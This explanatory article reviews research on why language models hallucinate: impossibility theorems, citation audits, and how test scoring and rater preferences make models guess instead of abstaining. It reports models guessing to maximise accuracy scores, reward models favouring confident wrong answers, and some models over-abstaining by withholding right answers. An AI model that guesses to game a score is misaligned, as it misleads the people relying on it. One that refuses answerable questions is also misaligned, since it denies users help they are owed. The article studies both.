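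The best-known test of copied falsehoods is TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021. Its questions target popular misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The larger models they tested were generally less truthful, which the researchers explained by saying that larger models are better at imitating human text, including its myths. The test is now mainly of historical interest, because its questions and answers have been public for years and current models may have seen them in training.

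### What larger models and outside storage change

Errors caused by a shortage of memory should become less common as models grow. In Naser's audit, 49.4 per cent of references from Llama 4 Scout failed the strict match, compared with 33.5 per cent from the larger Llama 4 Maverick. The figures for GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini were 23.3 and 11.4 per cent. The larger model in each pair also did better under the looser match. However, the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 failed more often than Haiku 3.5.

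*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that general rules and arbitrary facts compete for a model's limited memory. In its experiments, training on additional facts that followed from simpler ones didn't necessarily help a model tell true simple facts from false ones, and more complex rules could require a larger model. Larger models reduced this competition. Recall failures are harder to fix, as the Gemma results show, but reasoning before answering recovers many of the lost facts.

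Outside storage, such as a database or search engine, removes the memory limit in principle, but the model still has to use what it finds. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for the details of 931 real papers, with web search on. The models got 83.6 per cent of the details right, but only 50.9 per cent of the references were entirely correct. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones, which suggests that the models still relied heavily on memory. When the models revised their answers against database records, the share of entirely correct references rose to 78.3 per cent.

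Neither remedy directly addresses the other two causes. A larger model that still receives whole words as tokens doesn't receive their individual letters. A search engine doesn't supply them either, though a short program can count them. Copied falsehoods may become more common as models grow, unless later training corrects them, and a search helps only if the documents it finds don't repeat the mistake.

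## Has it been proved that errors can never be eliminated?

A program that always abstains never states a falsehood, so nobody can prove that every possible language model must make errors. Any proof that errors are inevitable has to assume something more about the model. The statistical bounds of Kalai and his co-authors, for example, assume that it is calibrated. Other researchers have used economics, the theory of computation, and a branch of learning theory from the 1960s, and several of them conclude that hallucination is inevitable. Their theorems usually rule out less than the titles of their papers suggest.

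### A truth built to defeat the models

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a program that always finishes and gives one output for each input. It represents the truth as a function f that gives each question exactly one correct answer. By its definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one question differently from f.

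Their proof uses diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor developed in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They number the models and the possible questions, then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. With four models and four yes-or-no questions, the result might look like this.

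| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Yes** | No | No | Yes |
| Model 2 | Yes | **Yes** | No | No |
| Model 3 | No | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Model 4 | No | No | Yes | **No** |
| The truth | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Every model gets the question with its own number wrong. The list in the proof is infinite and has a separate row for each model at each stage of training, so further training only moves a model to another row that also contains an error. In a stronger version, the correct answer to question i differs from the answers of all the first i models, so model 5 is wrong on question 5 and every later question. This version requires an unlimited supply of possible answers, which strings of text provide.

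The proof starts with the models and then picks a truth, f, that contradicts them. It doesn't show that every model must get some of the actual facts about birthdays or chemistry wrong. In Xu and colleagues' theorems, a program can compute f, and that program is itself a model that is never wrong about f. So no single computable truth can make every program err. Their theorem about a list of models covers only lists that a computer can generate, such as programs that run within certain time limits. Their theorem about all computable models uses a different f for each model.

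Time limits put some natural tasks out of reach. For example, no existing computer could list every string of 100 letters that uses only a and b, because there are about 10³⁰ of them. Xu and colleagues count such tasks among the problems on which models are bound to hallucinate. A model could truthfully respond that the list is too long to write out, but their formal definition counts that response as an error because f allows only one correct output.

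In their discussion, however, they accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They claim only that a model that answers some questions outside its training data will hallucinate "in some formal world", which may have nothing in common with ours. They also say that their theorem about all computable models doesn't apply to a model that can consult a database or a calculator, because it then gets information about f from outside its training examples.

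Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, restate the diagonal argument and conclude that hallucination-free models are mathematically impossible. Their proof that each model fails infinitely often contains a slip, because its rule contradicts each model on only one question, but listing every model infinitely often repairs it. They add an argument from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for every program. If a model always responded "stops" or "runs forever" and was wrong about only finitely many programs, a programmer could add a list of corrections and get a program that was always right, which Turing ruled out. Such a model must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs.

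This argument improves on the diagonal one by using a question that programmers do ask, which is whether a loop will end. But it works only if the model has to choose one of the two answers every time. Mohsin and colleagues object that refusing to answer "reveals incompleteness". It does, but an incomplete set of answers can still be free of errors.

### Infinitely many errors can be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by constructing a single truth on which every computable model gets infinitely many questions wrong. No program can compute this truth, because a model that ran such a program would get every question right. But they point out that the number of questions a model gets wrong doesn't determine how often its users see a wrong answer.

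Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, and in general question i with probability 2⁻ⁱ. A model that answers the first twenty questions correctly and gets all the others wrong fails on infinitely many questions. The probability that a user asks one of them is

2⁻²¹ + 2⁻²² + 2⁻²³ + … = 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.00000095

or about one in a million.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that one training method can make the probability of error as close to zero as desired. This holds whatever the correct answers are and whatever mix of questions users ask, provided that the method gets enough correct examples drawn from the same mix. The method, which they call Rote Memorizer, stores each example question with its answer, looks up new questions among them, and returns an empty response if it finds no match.

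The amount of training data needed can be impractically large. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters, over a thousand trillion times the number of tokens in Llama 3.1 405B's training text. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can avoid this kind of growth as strings get longer unless it assumes something about language or the facts. Real questions and answers follow patterns, so a real model can need far less data, but the theorem doesn't establish how much less.

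Suzuki and colleagues argue that if a model often errs in practice, the cause is its data or its training method, not the diagonal argument. This is convincing, and their own method, Rote Memorizer, provides a further reason to accept it. Rote Memorizer fails on infinitely many inputs, but every failure is an empty response. They count an empty response as a hallucination whenever the truth requires some other answer, but it states nothing false, so it isn't a hallucination in the ordinary sense of the word.

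Whether an error rate of one in a million is negligible depends on the use and on who is asking. Suzuki and colleagues compare it with data compression, where engineers routinely accept a tiny probability of losing information. But an attacker who searches for failures, or a mathematician who works only on the hardest cases, won't ask the usual mix of questions. Someone who asked only questions from 21 onward would get a wrong answer every time.

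### What abstaining costs

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, examines how much of the computability argument still holds if a system may answer Yes, No or Abstain. A system is sound if none of its definite answers is wrong, and it covers a set of questions if it gives a definite answer to every question in the set. A system that always abstains is sound but covers nothing. Imamura's theorem concerns how much a sound system can cover.

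The main example comes from logic and uses the usual axioms for arithmetic with addition and multiplication, assumed to be consistent. Some sentences are provable from these axioms, such as "There are infinitely many prime numbers". Others, such as "7 is an even number", are refutable, meaning the axioms prove their negation. Kurt Gödel showed that some sentences are neither. There is no program that always finishes and responds Yes to every provable sentence and No to every refutable one, even if it may respond in any way to the rest.

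To see why, suppose that it does. Gödel's technique for building self-referential sentences lets a logician write a sentence S for which the axioms prove this:

S is true if and only if the program's response to S is not Yes.

The program fails on S whichever response it gives. The axioms are strong enough to prove what any finished computation produced. If the response is Yes, the axioms prove that it is Yes and so refute S, which means the program should have responded No. If the response is No or Abstain, the axioms prove that it isn't Yes and so prove S, which means the program should have responded Yes.

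Logicians call such a pair of sets computably inseparable. Raymond Smullyan published on this in 1958, and Imamura claims only a new application, not a new result in computability theory. If a system is right about both sets, the collection of questions it answers Yes to contains all of one set and none of the other, and the system is a program for deciding what belongs to that collection. No program can separate the two sets in this way, so no system can be right about both.

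A sound program must abstain on infinitely many sentences that have a proof or a refutation. If there were only finitely many, a programmer could add the missing answers by hand and produce the impossible program. A sound program can still answer many sentences, for example by searching all proofs up to a certain length and abstaining if it finds neither a proof nor a refutation. A longer search covers more sentences, but no fixed length covers them all. A search with no limit would eventually settle every provable or refutable sentence, but it would run forever on the others and never abstain.

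The obstacle disappears in simpler domains such as Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, because a program can decide every sentence in it. It also disappears for any finite list of birthdays. Imamura stresses that the theorem concerns the worst case and gives no estimate of how often real models err. The limit does not explain why a chatbot gets a birthday or a drug dose wrong.

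### Generating without identifying

A model might also avoid errors by choosing what to talk about. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies this possibility as a game between an algorithm and an adversary. The adversary secretly picks a "language", which here means any infinite set of strings, from a list that the algorithm also has. At each step the adversary reveals a string from the language, and it must eventually reveal them all. The algorithm responds with a string it hasn't yet seen, and nobody tells it whether that string belongs to the language. The algorithm wins if, after some finite number of steps, every string it produces belongs to the language. We can think of the language as the set of grammatical sentences, or as the set of true ones.

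Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980 studied a version of the problem in which the algorithm has to name the language, and showed that this is impossible for most interesting lists of languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm that only has to generate strings can eventually stop making errors for every countable list, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the list is infinite, there may be no way to tell in advance how many examples that will take.

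Suppose the list contains the set of all integers and, for each integer, the set of all integers from that one upwards. The adversary has so far shown −3, 0, 5 and 12. Then 13 must be in the adversary's set, because every set on the list that contains these four numbers also contains 13. An algorithm that always names an integer larger than any shown so far will never be wrong, even though it can't determine whether the adversary's set has a smallest member.

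*On Characterizations for Language Generation* summarises how the general algorithm works.

According to this 2024 paper, the algorithm starts each step by keeping only the languages that contain every example so far. It then forms a sequence from these in which each language is a subset of all the earlier ones, and picks a new string from the last language it has reached. After enough steps, the sequence includes the true language, and every later language is a subset of the true one, so the algorithm's strings are valid.

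The cautious algorithm gives up breadth. In the example, it never outputs −4, though −4 may well belong to the adversary's set. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this narrowing with mode collapse, in which an image generator produces only a few kinds of picture. They left open whether the narrowing is necessary. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) also examines that question.

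Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that for most interesting lists of languages, a system that generates text one token at a time cannot combine breadth with an end to errors, if breadth means that every valid string not yet shown remains a possible output. This holds even if the system also calls other software. Such a system can do both only for lists on which it is possible to identify the language, and Gold and Angluin had shown that there are few of these.

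With the whole numbers, the adversary can show −3 and larger numbers until the algorithm's possible outputs are exactly the unseen numbers above −3. An algorithm with full breadth and no errors must reach this point, because −3 might be the smallest member. The adversary then shows −4, waits for the algorithm to adjust, does the same with −5, and so on. This process reveals all the whole numbers, but the algorithm excludes valid ones infinitely often along the way. An algorithm that never excluded them would risk errors forever if the set did have a smallest member.

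Kalavasis and colleagues also found that an algorithm can achieve both validity and breadth for every countable list if it sees invalid strings labelled as such. In the example, it would eventually learn that −4 was invalid. They suggest that feedback in post-training could serve the same purpose for language models.

### Errors that never stop but become rare

Requiring an algorithm to produce every valid string is a strict standard. Kleinberg and Wei instead measured the share of valid strings that an algorithm produces, counting the strings in a fixed order. They found an algorithm that, for every countable list of candidate languages, eventually stops making errors and still produces at least half of the valid strings. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because the adversary may reveal the other half first.

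*A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) adds deadlines. It ranks strings from simpler or more plausible to less so, and counts a string only if the algorithm produces it by a deadline that depends on its rank. For some lists, any algorithm that eventually stops making errors can do almost arbitrarily badly, however generous the deadlines. The adversary uses a chain of sets, each inside the next and each a tiny part of the whole. For a very long time it shows only examples from a small set. A cautious algorithm has to stay inside that set in case there is nothing more, and by the time the adversary reveals a larger one, most of the deadlines have passed.

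Ganju and colleagues solve the problem with an algorithm that occasionally gambles. It produces half of the strings on time while its error rate falls towards zero. The deadlines must grow faster than in proportion to rank, since otherwise even allowing this much error isn't enough.

An error rate can approach zero even if the errors never stop. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) gives the example of an algorithm that errs only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It makes 19 errors in the first million steps and ten more by the billionth. The paper proves that tolerating such errors can greatly increase coverage when the adversary permanently withholds most of the language. If the adversary reveals almost nothing, the paper's guarantee approaches full coverage, while the best earlier guarantee for an algorithm that stops erring is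 close to zero.

For some collections of languages, a permanent error rate is unavoidable. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, show that for any rate above zero there is a collection on which an algorithm can keep its long-run error rate down to that level but no lower. On another collection, the adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a valid string. These collections are all uncountable, which means that their languages cannot all be put in a numbered list, even an infinite one. A countable collection can still be very rich, and could include every set of strings that a computer program can recognise. But Suzuki and colleagues caution that nobody can guarantee that the truth about the world comes from a countable collection.

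The game is also easier than a conversation. An algorithm that may say anything true can stick to safe subjects, but a user who asks about a drug dose needs that particular fact. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their result to prompts that the algorithm has to continue, but any valid continuation counts, whether or not it contains what the user wanted to know.

### A world that outruns the training data

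The positive results so far assume that the future resembles the past. Suzuki and colleagues assume that the training questions come from the same mix that users will ask, and in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game the language never changes. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, rejects the assumption that the future resembles the past. In an open world, neither the future nor the range of tasks has fixed limits, and patterns that held in the training data may fail later. Xu borrows Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that is fed at the same time every day and still expects to be fed on the day it is slaughtered.

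Xu doesn't count every error as a hallucination. A model that names Chang'an as the capital of China has outdated knowledge, which Xu treats separately. A model that contradicts its own training data has a false memory, which developers can in principle correct. The errors Xu considers inevitable are false generalisations, where several patterns fit the data and the model adopts one that turns out to be wrong. No finite amount of experience can rule this out.

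That argument shows only that no prediction is guaranteed to be correct, which is weaker than showing that some prediction must be wrong. We can reasonably expect a system that makes definite predictions forever to be mistaken sometimes, but this expectation is itself a generalisation from experience. A system can also avoid error by claiming less. For example, "The farmer has brought food every day so far" is still true on the morning the turkey is killed.

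Xu answers that nobody wants a machine that responds "I don't know" to everything outside its records. A system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x, for example, should be able to work out 1 × 2. But that answer follows logically from the two facts, so giving it involves no risk. A medical diagnosis would be a better example, because the symptoms may fit several diseases and a doctor who names one goes beyond the evidence. Even then, the doctor can call it the most likely explanation, which may be useful and true even if the patient turns out to have something else.

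### An auction inside the model

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for the problem in how a model combines its internal information. Suppose a user asks how talks between two countries ended. The model has information that the talks took place and that one country wanted a trade agreement, but none about the outcome. It could invent a 15 per cent cut in tariffs. It could say only that it doesn't know the outcome, which would leave out relevant information, or deny knowing about the talks, which would be untrue. Or it could say that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement but that it doesn't know the result.

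Karpowicz sets four requirements: the model's components must report their information truthfully, the combined answer must have no more confidence than the components supplied, every relevant component must contribute, and the answer must be the best that the available knowledge allows. The main theorem is that no method of combining the reports can meet all four requirements when the components compete over a fact they all hold.

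The proof comes from mechanism design, the part of economics that studies rules for auctions and collective decisions. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed that if the rules make honesty each participant's best strategy and also lead to the best decision, the payments between participants can't in general add up to zero. Karpowicz treats the model's components as bidders and the imbalance in payments as unearned confidence.

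This probably does not describe a language model. Bidders need payments because they have their own interests and might lie to advance them. A model's components are trained together to reduce a single penalty, so they have no obvious need for payments. Karpowicz calls this version idealised and offers two others, which replace payments with penalties on probabilities. One applies when components assign different probabilities to the token that actually occurs. The other applies whenever a transformer, the usual design for language models, adds up its components' scores, but it depends on a particular accounting convention.

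An average shows how such an imbalance can arise. If one component gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5. The logarithmic penalty for 0.5 is 0.69, but the average of the two separate penalties is 1.20. This imbalance is not a fault, because it means the combined forecast did better than its parts did on average.

Karpowicz acknowledges that the measured excess of confidence changes if an analyst divides the same model into different components, even though the model's output stays the same, and that the excess can accompany a correct answer. Another theorem in the paper shows that useful reasoning has to break the strict form of the confidence requirement, so Karpowicz advises against making that form a safety goal. Karpowicz also says the paper doesn't prove that every model or every query must fail. In the example of the talks, the last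 response is true and uses everything the model knows, and its only drawback is that the user may find it unsatisfying.

### What each side holds fixed

OpenAI lists the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a common misconception, arguing that they are not "because language models can abstain when uncertain". This argument rests on different assumptions from Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli's paper, whose title it seems to contradict.

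| If the model must … | … then it can't also … | If we drop the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| always give a definite answer | be right about whether every program stops | It can abstain on the cases it can't settle |
| keep every valid statement possible | stop making errors, for most lists of languages | It can keep to statements that are safe |
| be calibrated | avoid guessing about arbitrary facts it never saw | It can repeat known facts or abstain |
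| go beyond its evidence to be useful | have a guarantee against error | It can state only what the evidence supports |

OpenAI considers a model that makes no false statements but may leave questions unanswered. The company says accuracy will never reach 100 per cent because some questions are unanswerable. Imamura's theorem is compatible with this position because it limits what a sound system can cover but doesn't rule one out.

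None of these theorems defines usefulness, so it is the hardest requirement to assess. A service that answers a fixed set of checked questions and abstains on all others can be free of errors, and some people would find it useful. For a general assistant that may abstain, none of these results sets a minimum error rate above zero on the questions people actually ask. They don't provide a practical way to reach zero either.

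OpenAI's reply also addresses only errors about which a model is uncertain. A model that has learned a wrong date from a mistaken source may give that date a high probability, so a rule to abstain when uncertain won't stop it. To eliminate errors, a model would have to abstain even when it is confident but wrong. Rote Memorizer avoids confident errors only because Suzuki and colleagues assume that all its training examples are correct.

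## Why do models guess when they could say they do not know?

OpenAI replied to the impossibility theorems that a language model can always abstain, but DeepSeek-V3 guessed at Adam Kalai's birthday three times. Kalai and colleagues attribute such guessing partly to how developers score their models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a model scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining.

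### What a guess is worth

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a probability p of being right. Under right-or-wrong scoring, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, so giving the best answer earns p points on average. Guessing therefore never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better on average if p is above 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing scores better by assuming that the list of possible answers is finite and contains a right one, so at least one answer must have some chance of being right.

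An examiner can change this by deducting L points for each wrong answer. A guess then earns, on average:

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if p × (1 + L) is greater than L. So the model should guess only if:

p > L/(1 + L)

| Penalty for an error (L) | Guess only if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score for a guess with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 |
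| 1 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 |

The examiner could instead give credit for abstaining. If a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0.75 and an error scores 0, a guess is again worthwhile only if it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. The two schemes are equivalent, because subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 turns 1, 0.75 and 0 into 1, 0 and −3.

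Penalties for errors are common in human exams. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) gives models a version for multiple-choice questions, in which a wrong answer to a question with N options loses 1/(N − 1) points. By the formula above, the threshold for answering is then 1/N. With four options, blind guessing gains nothing on average, but a model that is 30 per cent sure should still answer. So this penalty is too small to make models abstain when they are in serious doubt.

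### Ten popular tests

Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests featured on four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". These include the multiple-choice exams MMLU-Pro and GPQA, as well as SWE-bench, in which models repair real software and an admission of uncertainty scores the same as a failed repair.

The exception is WildBench, in which language models grade responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. But under its grading instructions, a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets a 3 or 4, and a fair response with some hallucinations gets a 5 or 6, so "I don't know" could score lower than a partly invented answer.

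Results from two OpenAI models show how accuracy alone can mislead. Kalai and colleagues ran both models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first without mentioning the scoring and then with an instruction to always give a best guess.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
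| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the prompt didn't mention scoring, o4-mini got more questions right than GPT-5-mini but made nearly four times as many errors. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would still put o4-mini first. If each error lost a point, o4-mini would score −56 per cent and GPT-5-mini −5 per cent. GPT-5-mini also gave up few correct answers by abstaining. When it was told to guess, the share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points, but the share it got right rose by only about 6, so more than nine in ten of the extra answers were wrong.

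### Stating the penalty in the question

A model can't adjust to a penalty it has no information about. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule alongside each question. A prompt might say that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50 per cent likely to be right.

A February 2026 experiment tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. With this method, the model answers each question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The experiment ran four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without the method. Each cell below gives the average score without the method, then with it.

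| Model | Rule unstated, L = 0 | Rule unstated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

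The first column of scores shows ordinary accuracy, which the mitigation lowered for every model. The difference between the first two columns is each model's error rate. For GPT-5, the mitigation cut errors from 44 to 14 per cent of questions and right answers from 49 to 42 per cent. Most people would probably accept that trade, but an accuracy score reflects only the drop in right answers.

The mitigation improved every score when the rule was stated. But it also helped at L = 1 when the rule was unstated, so the penalty alone was enough to make it worth adopting. Stating the rule also raised all four models' scores at L = 1 without the mitigation, with GPT-5 rising from 0.05 to 0.18. At L = 0, the mitigation no longer reduced accuracy once the rule was stated, partly because Kalai and colleagues changed the mitigation for that case. Since the instructions there were never to abstain, the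 model chose the better of its two answers instead.

With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the mitigation, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. The models were overconfident, in that they kept answering when their chance of being right was below the stated threshold.

### Whether models respond to the stakes

The four models abstained more as the threshold rose, in all cases but one. Other experiments have found a much weaker response. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with penalties for wrong answers from 0.1 to 100. At 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99 per cent sure. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the models still answered nearly every question.

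Models often answered when their own stated confidence was low enough to justify abstaining. When the researchers applied the threshold formula to GPT-5-mini's stated confidence to decide whether it should answer, its average score at penalties of 10 or more rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. The score was still negative because the stated confidence was too high. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

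Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of the threshold from the effect of the wording. The main tests gave 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the rule as Kalai and colleagues worded it. At a threshold of 75 per cent, the models abstained on 20 per cent of questions. Moon then added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", which raised abstention to 91 per cent. Raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent should have increased abstention or left it unchanged, but it reduced abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it.

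These models responded to the mention of abstaining and hardly at all to the number. They are much weaker than the four in Kalai and colleagues' experiment, so the result may not hold for the best models. Even so, it means that a high abstention rate under an open rubric isn't enough to show that a model is weighing the stakes.

### The cost of refusing too much

One of the models Moon tested, OLMo 3, declined 483 of 500 questions at a threshold of 50 per cent. When told to answer those 483 anyway, it got 32 per cent right, so it had withheld about 155 right answers. It could have given some of them, but giving them all would have meant giving many wrong answers too. When Moon estimated each answer's chance of being right and applied the threshold to those estimates, the 12 models answered 46 per cent of the questions on average, and 71 per cent of those answers were right. Making the estimates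 required a sample of questions with known answers. When they were fitted to one set of questions and applied to another, this method sometimes did worse than letting the models decide when to abstain.

Simply telling a model to admit ignorance can also make it withhold correct answers. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three models questions, often about obscure facts, and told them to respond "I don't know" when uncertain. The share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell from 97 to 29 per cent. The share of those answers that were wrong fell from 53 to 22 per cent, but the model withheld more than half of the right answers it could have given. Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2 per cent of the questions, which made it useless, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70 per cent.

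I-CALM is an alternative prompt that asks for a confidence figure with each answer, states a payoff of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, and adds short principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. If p is the probability that an answer is right, guessing has a higher expected payoff than abstaining only when p − (1 − p) exceeds 0.4, which means p must be above 70 per cent. With this prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56 per cent of the questions and kept 81 per cent of its right answers. But 36 per cent of the answers it gave were wrong, whereas a model that applied the 70 per cent threshold accurately would have had an error rate below 30 per cent.

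Each part of the prompt affected the results. Without the request for a confidence figure, GPT-5 mini's coverage dropped to 25 per cent. Without the payoffs, it rose to 76 per cent, and 43 per cent of the answers were wrong. But the model wasn't using the payoffs to calculate when to answer. In a version without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for an error from 1 to 100. This should have stopped nearly all guessing, but the share of wrong answers barely changed, from 41.8 to 42.5 per cent. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 cut that share to 28.5 per cent, even though a model that maximised its score would have abstained every time at that reward.

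A simple alternative to I-CALM is to collect all the model's answers and drop those with the lowest stated confidence. When both methods answered the same share of questions, this gave fewer wrong answers than I-CALM (32 per cent) for GPT-5 mini, but I-CALM did slightly better for Gemini and clearly better for Llama.

### Questions that come without a scoring rule

Someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday rarely says how bad a wrong date would be. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, tests that do not state their scoring rule are closer to ordinary use. A good score on a test that states its penalty for wrong answers shows that a model can adjust to the penalty, but not that it can judge for itself how cautious to be. A company running a specialised service could state a penalty in its instructions to the model, but a general chatbot would still have to infer the stakes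 from the question.

Some errors also do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues remark that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift, and that overstating such a limit is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student study. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), which trains models with a reward of +1, 0 or −λ, suggests a λ of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which correspond to thresholds of 50 and 99 per cent. But using a single λ for medicine penalises a misspelt drug name as heavily as a tenfold overdose. Abstaining can also do harm. Zong and colleagues describe an injured person who needs to know the deadline for filing a legal complaint. If the deadline may be close and the person can't afford a lawyer, an uncertain answer from someone who recently filed a similar case could be better than none.

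Ideally, that answer would come with a warning, but three-way scoring has no category for a reply like "Probably June, but check", which is neither a plain answer nor an abstention. Some researchers use finer scales. In a rating prompt from *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), a confident falsehood scores 1 out of 5, a hesitant falsehood 2, and "I don't know" 3. Graders can also disagree about what counts as an abstention. For one model in Moon's study, a language model that judged the content of each reply counted 20 per cent of replies as abstentions, while a program that looked for an explicit abstention in the first sentence counted 1 per cent.

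Giving credit for hedges would help only if they distinguished wrong answers from right ones, and at present they do so poorly. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75 per cent of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for unhedged ones. Only 27 of 471 answers to questions that lacked necessary context mentioned the gap or stated an assumption. When a question contains an abbreviation like PGGB, asking what field it comes from would often be the most useful response, but right-or-wrong scoring gives no credit for that either.

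### What users and raters prefer

Like leaderboards, training on people's preferences between responses can reward guessing if people like confident answers. In an early study, *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) showed 71 people pairs of ChatGPT responses about recent events that the model couldn't know about. They told participants that one response admitted this and the other gave false information. Participants still chose the falsehood in 70 per cent of 355 comparisons. The figure was 68 per cent in a second group, who then had to judge whether a sentence in their chosen response was true.

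People who need a fact probably would not knowingly choose a false one. The participants were online workers earning 50 cents for about three minutes' work, and nothing depended on the answers. They also rated accuracy as more important than confidence, and some said an admission of ignorance increased their trust. The statistical test treated all 355 choices as independent, although each person made five, so the result is less certain than it looks. Still, paid raters who compare responses for a developer may also have little personal need for the facts to be right.

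Later work found a similar bias in reward models, which developers train to predict which responses people will prefer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that all the reward models tested scored direct wrong answers higher than wrong answers that expressed uncertainty. Their accuracy in picking the right answer fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when that answer contained a hedge. A language model trained to score well on such a reward model would learn to leave hedges out.

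People who have to act on answers are more receptive to doubt. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the researchers hedged all the wrong statements and no others. Participants' acceptance of the wrong statements fell from 59 to 34 per cent, while their acceptance of right ones hardly changed. When the system decided where to hedge, about 31 per cent of its hedges landed on right statements, and acceptance of those statements fell from 87 to 49 per cent. The differences in this second condition were not statistically significant, but they suggest that users could dislike hedging without preferring falsehoods, because badly placed hedges make them reject good answers.

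### How much of the guessing does scoring explain?

Models learn to guess in pretraining, before anyone scores them on a test, so test scoring can explain only why later training fails to remove the guessing. Scoring could help guessing persist if developers choose between versions of a model by their test scores, or if they use a test's scoring directly as a training reward. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a reward of this kind for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Any response without the correct number gets zero, so an honest "I can't solve this" gets the same reward as a wrong answer.

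Kalai and colleagues' experiment doesn't measure either effect. It shows that accuracy scores give developers a reason to reject one mitigation, but not that any developer rejected it for that reason. Some developers have accepted lower accuracy. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA, and Claude Opus 4.5 left about a third of the questions unanswered when the prompt didn't mention scoring. Developers can also reward abstention in their own training, however public leaderboards score it.

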